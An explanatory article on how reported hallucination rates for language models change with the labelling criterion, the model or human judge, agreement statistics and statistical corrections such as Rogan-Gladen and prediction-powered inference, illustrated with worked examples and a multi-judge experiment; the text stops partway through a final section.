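# How much hallucination benchmark numbers depend on the judge and the definition

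## What a hallucination rate counts

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a statement in a language model's output that is false or that the model's source material does not support. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write equally fluent text whether the content is right or wrong, so a reader often cannot spot a hallucination without checking it. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared these hallucinations to psychological ones, which feel real but are not, and defined hallucination in generated text as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

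To compare models, researchers and companies run benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method, and report a hallucination rate, the share of scored items that a judge marks as hallucinated. The rate depends on several choices by the benchmark's designers. They choose a task, such as summarising an article or answering a trivia question, a criterion for which claims count as hallucinations, and a judge and its instructions. They also decide whether to score whole answers, sentences or single claims, how to combine the results when an answer contains both good and bad claims, and how to treat abstentions, the responses in which a model declines to answer or says it does not know.

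Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, publishes a leaderboard where all of these choices are visible. Vectara prompts each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the information in the passage, and adds "Do not infer." A detection model called HHEM then scores each summary as a whole between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara excludes refusals from the calculation and separately reports the share of articles that each model summarised. The same summaries would give a different percentage if the cut-off were 0.4 or if refusals counted as failures.

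Benchmarks of factual questions handle abstentions in at least three ways. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) divides it by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides it by the total number of questions.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

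Most benchmarks apply one of two criteria. Faithfulness means that every claim is supported by a given source or reference answer. Factual correctness means that no claim is false, whether or not the source or reference mentions it.

Checking an answer against a source document and checking it against the facts often give the same verdict, but an answer can pass either test and fail the other. Bang and colleagues describe a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the document places the games, the answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the document, while "Mars" is faithful but false. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. They expect a researcher who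 works on summarisation to call this a hallucination, and one who works on general question answering to disagree.

According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source text. Work on summarisation extended the word to any passage that the source document does not support, and as models began to answer questions from memory, many authors came to use it for any fluent but false statement about the world. Liu and colleagues propose that every benchmark specify its reference, the body of facts it checks claims against, and state which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then labelled true, false or unknown, and only the false ones count as hallucinations.

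Bang and colleagues instead judge hallucination against what the model had access to, either in its training data or in the prompt. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, they do not call the answer a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data, even though it has been false since the Paris games of 2024.

None of these criteria is right for every purpose. A summary of a medical record should contain only what is in the record, even if an added detail would be true. Someone who asks a chatbot a general question has no source in mind, so a correct extra detail does no harm. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, accept faithfulness as a target for summarisation and for answers drawn from retrieved documents. They object to labelling answers by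 faithfulness in benchmarks meant to measure factual correctness.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Much of the literature classifies hallucinations as intrinsic or extrinsic. The distinction goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), who studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. In their usage, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article. One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article mentioned Khan only as a candidate's likely rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician called Zac Goldsmith. Anything a reader can infer from the article does not count as a hallucination.

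Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. For example, the same article never gave the year of the mayoral election, but one system correctly supplied "2016". Maynez and colleagues collected 2,500 summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had one summary from each of four systems and a one-sentence summary by the journalist. Three trained annotators examined every summary, and it counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. By that count, the best system hallucinated in 73.1% of its summaries and the journalists in 76.9% of theirs. The journalists' sentences were introductions to the articles, and they often included true details that the rest of the article did not repeat.

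In a second round, annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google checked whether the unfaithful summaries were true. For the best system, 7.8% of all summaries were unfaithful but true, so measuring factual correctness instead of faithfulness would lower its rate from 73.1% to 65.3%. Maynez and colleagues left the journalists' sentences out of this round because they presumed them to be factual. If that is right, the journalists' rate would fall from 76.9% to about zero. The systems are long obsolete, but the example shows how much a rate can change with the criterion alone.

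Later authors kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their meaning. Ji and colleagues gave the now-standard definitions, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted by it. Their definition of intrinsic is narrower than the original. Maynez and colleagues gave "President Obama" as a possible intrinsic hallucination in a summary of an article that mentions both Barack Obama and the presidency without connecting them, even though nothing in such an article contradicts the phrase. Bang and colleagues then redefined extrinsic hallucinations as text that is inconsistent with the training data, and reclassified some claims that the input merely fails to support as intrinsic.

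Plainer terms avoid the confusion. A contradicted claim conflicts with the source. An unsupported claim is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may still be true. An inferred claim does not appear in the source, but a reader can derive it from the source alone or with some outside knowledge. Some benchmarks use finer labels.

### The two labelling rules

Valjakka and colleagues wrote both criteria as rules for questions that come with a short reference answer. Let *a* be the model's answer, *R* the reference and *c* any single claim in the answer. Then R ⊨ c means that the reference entails the claim, that is, provides sufficient evidence for it. R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts the claim. The label is 1 if the answer is hallucinated and 0 if it is acceptable.

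**Faithfulness:** y(a, R) = 1 if, for at least one claim c in a, R ⊭ c

**Factual correctness:** y(a, R) = 1 if, for at least one claim c in a, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false

The faithfulness rule rejects an answer if it contains any claim that the reference does not entail. The factual rule rejects an answer only if it contradicts the reference or gives a false specific, such as a wrong date, name or number. Suppose the question is about the capital of France and the reference answer is "Paris". The reply "Paris, founded in 1887" fails the factual rule because the date is false, even though the rest of the answer is correct. "I am not sure" passes because it asserts nothing specific.

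The rules give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. A correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks fails only the faithfulness rule. Such answers are common when references are short, because a reference of one or two words entails very little. When Valjakka and colleagues gave model judges each rule in turn, most of the judges agreed more closely with human labels of factual correctness under the factual rule.

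If everything in the reference is true, it cannot entail a false claim, and a consistent reference cannot entail a claim that it contradicts. Every answer that fails the factual rule therefore also fails the faithfulness rule, so a perfect judge scoring the same answers would report a hallucination rate at least as high for faithfulness as for factual correctness.

The ordering doesn't hold when the reference is wrong. An answer that repeats the error is faithful but false, and an answer that corrects it fails both rules, because even the factual rule counts any conflict with the reference as a hallucination. References do contain errors. Bang and colleagues had a model write the reference answers for one of their tests, and found that 97.2% of the subset they checked were correct.

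An invented example illustrates both rules. The source has two sentences: "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." A model asked about Curie makes four claims.

| Claim in the answer | Relation to the source | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie won the physics prize in 1903. | stated | acceptable | acceptable |
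| She won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences. | inferred | acceptable | acceptable |
| She grew up in Warsaw. | true but absent | hallucinated | acceptable |
| Her chemistry prize came in 1921. | contradicted | hallucinated | hallucinated |

Counted claim by claim, the hallucination rate is 50% under faithfulness and 25% under factual correctness. The table marks the second claim as supported, but that depends on knowing that physics and chemistry are separate sciences. A judge told to allow no inference could reject the claim, which would raise the faithfulness rate to 75%. If the unit is the whole answer, the date of 1921 is enough to fail it under both definitions. Without that last claim, the answer would pass under factual correctness but still fail under faithfulness because of the claim about Warsaw.

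### People, model judges and trained detectors

Researchers usually check other judges against human annotators, who can look things up and follow a detailed protocol. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators compared each answer with the reference first, and searched Wikipedia or the web only when the reference did not settle a claim. Human annotation is also slow and expensive, so few benchmarks can afford it for every answer of every new model.

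A model judge is a language model prompted with instructions for labeling another model's output. Bang and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in two steps. It first decided whether an answer was an abstention. If not, it compared the answer with the reference and labeled it correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Bang and colleagues counted both incorrect and unverifiable answers as hallucinations. When they checked the judge's labels, it was right about abstention in 96.67% of cases and about correctness in 95.56%. A model judge's criterion is set by its prompt, so changing a few words can change the criterion.

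Trained detectors, such as HHEM, are models built specifically to detect hallucinations. A detector returns a score, and its owner picks the cut-off. The criterion comes mostly from the examples in its training data. Entailment classifiers are closely related models, trained to classify whether one text follows from another. When used to check whether an answer follows from the reference, an entailment classifier applies the faithfulness rule by construction. As Valjakka and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish false claims from true ones that are missing from the reference.

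### How researchers measure agreement

Two judges who label the same answers will disagree about some of them, and there are several ways to express how much. Suppose that a person and a model judge each label 100 answers:

| | Person: hallucinated | Person: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model judge: hallucinated** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Model judge: acceptable** | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

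Percent agreement is the share of answers that the judge and the person label the same way, here 8 + 78 = 86%. It is easy to understand but can mislead badly. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the person 90% of the time, more than the judge in the table does. This happens because agreement on negative cases makes up most of the total when positive cases are rare, as Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers.

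Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ that two judges would reach if each handed out labels at random, in the same proportions as before:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the table, the person marks 10% of answers as hallucinated and the model judge marks 20%. By chance they would both choose "hallucinated" for 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of answers and both choose "acceptable" for 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%, so pₑ is 0.74. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that passes everything scores 0. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. Here the two judges disagree on 14% of answers, a little over half the 26% expected from random labelling.

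Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea, but it calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all judges and adds a small correction for sample size. For this table, alpha is about 0.45. It also works with any number of judges and with missing labels, so it suits projects where each judge labels only part of the data. Fleiss' kappa is another chance-corrected measure for more than two judges.

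Balanced accuracy takes one judge's labels, usually the person's, as the truth and measures how well the other judge's labels match them. The model judge catches 8 of the 10 hallucinated answers, a sensitivity of 80%, and passes 78 of the 90 acceptable ones, a specificity of 86.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 83.3%. A judge that passes everything, rejects everything or guesses scores 50%.

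These statistics depend to different degrees on how common hallucinations are. If half of the 100 answers were hallucinated and the model judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its balanced accuracy would stay at 83.3% but its kappa would rise from 0.46 to 0.67. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks with very different shares of hallucinated answers. In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, two people labeled the same 300 answers and agreed on 90.3% of them, hardly more than the judge that reads nothing achieved in the example above. But because hallucinations were common in that study, chance agreement was only about 50%, so kappa was 0.808.

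Annotators can also reach a high kappa while applying the wrong criterion. If a benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness but two annotators both judge faithfulness, they can agree almost perfectly and still mislabel every answer that adds a true detail.

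## How a judge's mistakes change the reported rate

A judge can mark an acceptable answer as hallucinated, which raises the reported rate, or pass a hallucinated answer, which lowers it. The size of each effect depends on the judge's error rates and on how often the model really hallucinates.

Let *t* be the true hallucination rate, *Se* the judge's sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The judge correctly flags a share *Se* of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags a share 1 − *Sp* of the acceptable ones. The reported rate *r* is the sum of both groups:

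r = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

For a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the formula gives these results per 1,000 answers:

| True rate | Hallucinated answers flagged | Acceptable answers flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 6.5% |
| 4% | 32 | 48 | 8.0% |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 20.0% |
| 40% | 320 | 30 | 35.0% |

When hallucinations are rare, most of the judge's errors are false positives, because there are far more acceptable answers to misjudge. At a true rate of 2%, 1,000 answers include 980 acceptable ones and 20 hallucinated ones, and three quarters of the answers the judge flags are acceptable. A model that never hallucinated would still have a reported rate of 5%. At a true rate of 20%, false positives and missed hallucinations cancel out, and above that the reported rate is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge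 Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which the errors cancel for any judge, which is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp) in the notation used here.

The table also shows that true rates of 2% and 4% come out as 6.5% and 8.0%, so a twofold difference nearly disappears. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that the reported difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.75, so a gap of 2 percentage points shrinks to 1.5. The ratio shrinks much more than the gap because false positives add almost 5 points to both models' scores. False positives also add random noise, and telling the two models apart with this judge takes about four times as many answers as with a perfect one.

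A judge that made no false positives would distort the results less. With a sensitivity of 80%, it would report true rates of 2% and 4% as 1.6% and 3.2%, so the second model's rate would still be twice the first's. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) treats its measured rate of 10.91% as a lower bound because its judges missed many replies that were aligned with the Chinese state but wrongly flagged at most 1.5% as aligned. This argument would be weaker for rare hallucinations, since a false-positive rate of 1.5% is almost as large as a true rate of 2%.

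A judge that agrees closely with people can still overstate a low hallucination rate several-fold. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. It missed 0.46% of the wrong answers and marked 8.5% of the right ones as wrong. If those error rates held for a model that hallucinates 2% of the time, the reported rate would be about 10%.

### When error rates differ between models

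So far both models faced a judge with the same error rates, which kept them in the right order. But a judge may find one model's answers harder to assess than another's, for example because they are longer. Suppose a judge checks answers claim by claim and wrongly flags 1% of good claims, independently of one another. It will pass 0.99⁵ = 95% of acceptable answers with five claims, but only 0.99⁸ = 92% of those with eight. If sensitivity stays at 80% for both, the ranking can reverse:

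| Model | True rate | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims per answer | 4% | 95% | 8.0% |
| Eight claims per answer | 2% | 92% | 9.4% |

The model that hallucinates half as often now looks worse. The order would reverse if the judge's specificity on the longer answers were anything below about 93.5%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it came out 12.7 points behind when Mistral Large was the judge and 11.5 points behind when Gemma 4 31B was. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time, lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. Mistral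 Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen.

A judge's consistent bias affects rankings less than it affects the reported rates. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 judge models mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. The marks from one judge, Mistral 7B, agreed only moderately with human marks on individual answers, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. The nine ranged from small Llama-2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, so they were probably easier to rank than models of similar quality.

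### Agreement can hide bias

Researchers often defend a judge by reporting how well it agrees with people, but agreement statistics count errors without showing their direction. Suppose people label 100 answers and find 20 hallucinated. Two judges then label the same answers:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged, out of 20 | 18 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers flagged, out of 80 | 8 | 1 |
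| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Reported rate | 26% | 12% |

Both judges make ten mistakes, but one gives a hallucination rate more than twice as high as the other. Thakur and colleagues saw the same problem in practice, where judges with more than 90% agreement could still give scores over 10 points away from the human ones. Valjakka and colleagues therefore report kappa, false-positive and false-negative rates, and the judge's hallucination rate minus the human one.

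Kappa depends heavily on the true rate when hallucinations are rare. The next table shows the judge from the first example, with sensitivity fixed at 80% and specificity at 95%, applied to models with different hallucination rates.

| True rate | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 92.0% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| 4% | 94.4% | 0.51 |
| 2% | 94.7% | 0.36 |
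| 1% | 94.9% | 0.22 |

As hallucinations become rarer, percent agreement rises and kappa falls, although the judge has not changed.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which ranks them in the same order as J. Balanced accuracy measures how much of the true difference between models remains in the reported rates, not how close a reported rate is to the true one. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. The judge with 81% balanced accuracy flagged 19.6% of the responses, while the judge with 75% flagged 11.6%.

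Another option is to choose the judge whose overall rate is closest to the human one. Ravikumar (2026) did this in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a study of models that recommend products or films missing from a catalogue. The chosen judge made 24 errors on 201 titles, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled, so the reported hallucination rate was only 4 percentage points too high. How much the errors cancel depends on the mix of hallucinated and correct answers. The judge in the first table has no net bias when the true rate is 20%, but when the true rate is 2%, its reported rate is more than three times too high.

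### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the reported rate can be solved for the true rate:

t = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) deals with medical tests, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill. In the running example, a reported rate of 6.5% becomes (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 2%, and 8.0% becomes 4%.

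The correction also fixes the reversed ranking if it uses each model's own specificity. For the model with longer answers, (0.0944 − 0.08) / 0.72 gives the true rate of 2%. With the other model's specificity of 95%, the same reported rate would be corrected to 5.9%. The ranking would still be reversed, and the gap between the models would be wider than before the correction.

The formula can return impossible values. Ravikumar applied it to four models' film recommendations, for which the judge had reported hallucination rates of 0.6% to 2.7%, and three of the corrected rates were negative. Ravikumar attributes this to a small human-labelled sample with only three hallucinated titles. The judge had wrongly rejected one of the 40 real films in the sample, and that single mistake was enough to make the three rates negative because it implied a false-positive rate of 2.5%, higher than three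 of the four reported rates.

If Se + Sp equals 1, the judge flags hallucinated and acceptable answers equally often. The denominator is then zero, and the reported rate carries no information about the true one.

### Confidence intervals

Dividing by J enlarges random error along with the signal. Suppose a model truly hallucinates in 2% of answers, the judge scores 1,000 answers, and its error rates are known exactly. The 95% margin of error is ±0.9 points with a perfect judge, ±2.0 points with the judge that has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, ±3.9 points with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and ±10.8 points with 50% and 75%.

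In practice, people have to estimate the error rates by labelling a sample of answers, called a calibration set, and this adds uncertainty. Rogan and Gladen's variance formula, which Lee and colleagues adapt for model judges, includes both sources:

variance = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of answers that only the judge scored, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of acceptable and hallucinated answers in the calibration set. The margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With 1,000 judged answers, 200 acceptable calibration answers and 50 hallucinated ones, the estimate of 2% has a margin of ±4.5 points. Even if the judge scored unlimited further answers, the margin would fall only to ±4.0 points, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is in the estimate of specificity.

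*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. Of 225 pregnant women, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction, which used an estimate of specificity from only 32 people, reduced the figure to 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with any rate from zero to above the original 5.3%.

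Corrected intervals are wider than those calculated from the raw scores, but they contain the true accuracy more often. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers. The raw-score intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

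Since the correction requires human labels, researchers could instead use those labels to estimate the hallucination rate without the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when each approach is more precise. By their condition, the judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity is worth correcting only if the true rate is between about 12% and 67%. At a true rate of 2%, a margin of ±1 point takes about 750 human labels without the judge and about 3,400 with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and none was good enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

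Some evaluations only need to show that a failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert that limit into the rate the judge would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit. With the judge in the example, showing that fewer than 5% of answers are hallucinated would require a reported rate below 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 8.75%, minus an allowance for uncertainty. They found that the test had much less statistical power when the judge's error rates had to be estimated than when they were known exactly.

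### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few human labels with many automatic ones without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and researchers calculate the judge's rate minus the human rate on that sample. They then subtract this difference from the judge's rate on the remaining answers.

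Suppose a judge marks 8.0% of a model's 10,000 answers as hallucinated. In a random sample of 500 other answers from the same model, people mark 22 (4.4%) as hallucinated and the judge marks 41 (8.2%). The judge's rate is 3.8 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 8.0% − 3.8% = 4.2%.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much influence the judge has:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the sample)

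Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. Researchers choose the λ that minimises the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods and proved that, in large samples, even the original version has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Their formulas give the following 95% margins for the running example's judge, with 10,000 judged answers and 500 human labels:

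| Method | True rate 4% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.7 points | ±4.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 points | ±2.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.5 points | ±2.7 points |

At a true rate of 4%, only PPI++ improves on using the human labels alone, and not by much. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. With 500 human labels, PPI++ has an effective sample size of about 690 at the 4% rate and 1,150 at the higher rate.

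Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. A judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For the judge in the example, it is 0.59 when the true hallucination rate is 30%, 0.29 at 4% and 0.18 at 2%. The same judge is therefore useful for a model that hallucinates often but nearly useless for one that rarely does. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, however closely the judge agrees with people, and shows that a judge with "substantial agreement" can produce a false finding.

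### What the corrections depend on

Each correction needs human labels from suitable answers. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the labelled sample as in the rest. This holds if the sample is random, but not if people label one model's answers and apply the result to another. The judge in the running example has no average error on a model with a true rate of 20%. Labels from that model would therefore leave another model's reported 8.0% unchanged, even if its true rate were 4%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 4%, because it depends only on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

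Its advantage disappears if the judge's error rates differ between models. In Fiedler's biology comparison, where the true difference was +4.8 points, applying one set of error rates to both models changed Mistral Large's estimated difference from −12.7 to −33.0 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave −0.2, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ with separate samples identified the right winner but estimated the difference at +14.9 points, with an interval that still excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or varies between models.

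According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that the choice of what to label does not depend on earlier results. Researchers who label only suspicious-looking answers need a method designed for that. The judge's error rates must also refer to the same unit as the reported rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught about 20% of the recurring failure patterns in an AI agent's conversations, and notes that this figure cannot properly be used to correct a rate calculated per conversational turn. On one batch the judge reported no failures at all, so there was nothing to scale up.

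All these methods assume that the human labels are correct. If annotators wrongly reject 1% of acceptable answers, the labels will show a rate of about 3% when the true rate is 2%. The error can be larger if annotators judge faithfulness instead of factual correctness. If 2% of answers contain a false claim and another 10% add a true detail that the reference lacks, they will mark 12% as hallucinated. The correction will then move the judge's rate towards 12%, and adding more labels will narrow the interval without removing this error.

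## Experiments that score the same answers with different judges and instructions

Two published hallucination rates usually come from different answering models, questions, judges and criteria. To isolate the effect of judging, researchers have several judges label the same set of answers. Any difference in the reported rate then comes from the judges or their instructions.

The most detailed experiment of this kind is by Valjakka and colleagues. They took 300 questions from three public sets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, giving 900 answers. One main annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness and found hallucinations in 44.7% of Llama's answers, 38.0% of Gemma's and 51.0% of Mistral's.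 The rate varied more between question sets than between models, at 72.3% on HotpotQA and about 30% on each of the other two.

Seven model judges then labelled the same answers. Four were commercial models, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and three were small open models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each judge worked with three prompts:

- The faithfulness prompt states the faithfulness rule and forbids outside knowledge.
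- The factual-correctness prompt states the factual rule, and also counts claims that contradict the rest of the answer. It warns that "absent from reference" does not mean "contradicted by reference", and sets out a series of yes-or-no questions.
- An extended version of the factual-correctness prompt adds rules for awkward cases, such as a reference that is itself a refusal to answer. It did not consistently improve on the shorter version.

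### The same answers at 13% and 99%

Valjakka and colleagues report each judge's bias, which is its hallucination rate minus the human rate. Adding the human rate to the bias gives the rate a benchmark using that judge would have published. In the table, the number before each arrow comes from the faithfulness prompt and the number after it from the factual-correctness prompt.

| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
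|---|---|---|---|
| **Main annotator** | **44.7%** | **38.0%** | **51.0%** |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% → 47.0% | 79.3% → 37.7% | 99.0% → 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.3% → 44.3% | 44.7% → 35.7% | 54.3% → 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.0% → 42.7% | 57.3% → 34.7% | 89.3% → 53.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59.7% → 43.0% | 46.0% → 36.0% | 68.7% → 46.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.3% → 40.0% | 56.3% → 29.7% | 60.0% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% → 47.0% | 66.3% → 32.7% | 71.3% → 45.0% |
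| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% → 20.7% | 59.0% → 22.3% | 58.3% → 12.7% |

The measured hallucination rate for Mistral's 300 answers ranges from 12.7% to 99.0%, depending on the judge and the prompt. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, changing only the prompt shifts the rate by 40 percentage points. In 19 of the 21 pairings of judge and answering model, the judge's agreement with the main annotator, measured by kappa, was higher under the factual-correctness prompt. Llama-3-8B was the judge in both exceptions.

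GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the two most capable judges, and they differed most under the faithfulness prompt. Of the 147 Mistral answers that the annotator accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28. Valjakka and colleagues did not identify the cause. GPT-5.4 may have applied the prompt literally, since almost any full sentence contains something that a one- or two-word reference does not support. Claude Opus 4.7 may have overlooked harmless additions despite the instruction to count them. If so, it came close to the human labels partly because it did not follow the prompt. Nobody labelled these answers for faithfulness, so the experiment cannot show which model judged faithfulness better.

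The faithfulness prompt also distorted the gaps between the answering models. The annotator scored Mistral 13 points behind Gemma. GPT-5 mini scored it 32 points behind with the faithfulness prompt and 19 points behind with the other prompt. The annotator's scores for Llama and Gemma differed by almost 7 points, but GPT-5.4's scores with the faithfulness prompt differed by less than 2, because both models were already near 80%.

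All four commercial judges ranked the models in the same order as the annotator with all three prompts, with Gemma best and Mistral worst. The small open judges matched that order in only two of nine combinations of judge and prompt. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B completely reversed the order and ranked Mistral best. It caught 49% of Gemma's hallucinated answers but only 24% of Mistral's, so the model with the most hallucinations benefited most from the judge's misses. Llama-3-8B had passed a check of six simple cases with this prompt, including a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false one, so a judge can evidently follow a rule on simple examples and still fail to apply it to real answers.

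### Criterion or wording?

Besides using a different criterion, the factual-correctness prompt is longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which might have helped the judges by itself. To separate the effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt. GPT-5 mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. The annotator's rate for the full set was 44.6%.

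| Prompt | Reported rate | Kappa with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, short | 72.7% | 0.41 |
| Faithfulness, structured | 78.1% | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness, short | 43.8% | 0.71 |
| Factual correctness, structured | 44.1% | 0.74 |

Switching the criterion between factual correctness and faithfulness changed the hallucination rate by 29 points with the short prompts and 34 points with the structured ones. Adding structure to the factual-correctness prompt hardly affected the rate and changed only 4.3% of the labels. Adding it to the faithfulness prompt reduced agreement with the annotator, perhaps because the judge searched more thoroughly for unsupported claims. The short factual-correctness prompt gets nearly the full benefit from a two-sentence definition, which includes the rule that true information missing from the reference is not a hallucination.

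This experiment also repeated two conditions from the main one, which gives a rough idea of how much a judge varies between runs. GPT-5 mini's rate for Gemma's answers under the original faithfulness prompt rose from 57.3% to 60.0%, and the other five rates changed by 1.3 points or less. Small differences between prompts could therefore be noise, but a difference of 30 points is too large to be explained that way.

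### Removing the extra details

If faithfulness judges reject good answers because of added details, they should accept the same answers once those details are removed. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on the 140 answers that both of their annotators had accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol cut each answer down to its core by only deleting words. People then checked that each core still gave the same answer to the question and discarded two that didn't. The average length of the remaining 138 fell from 48 words to 16.

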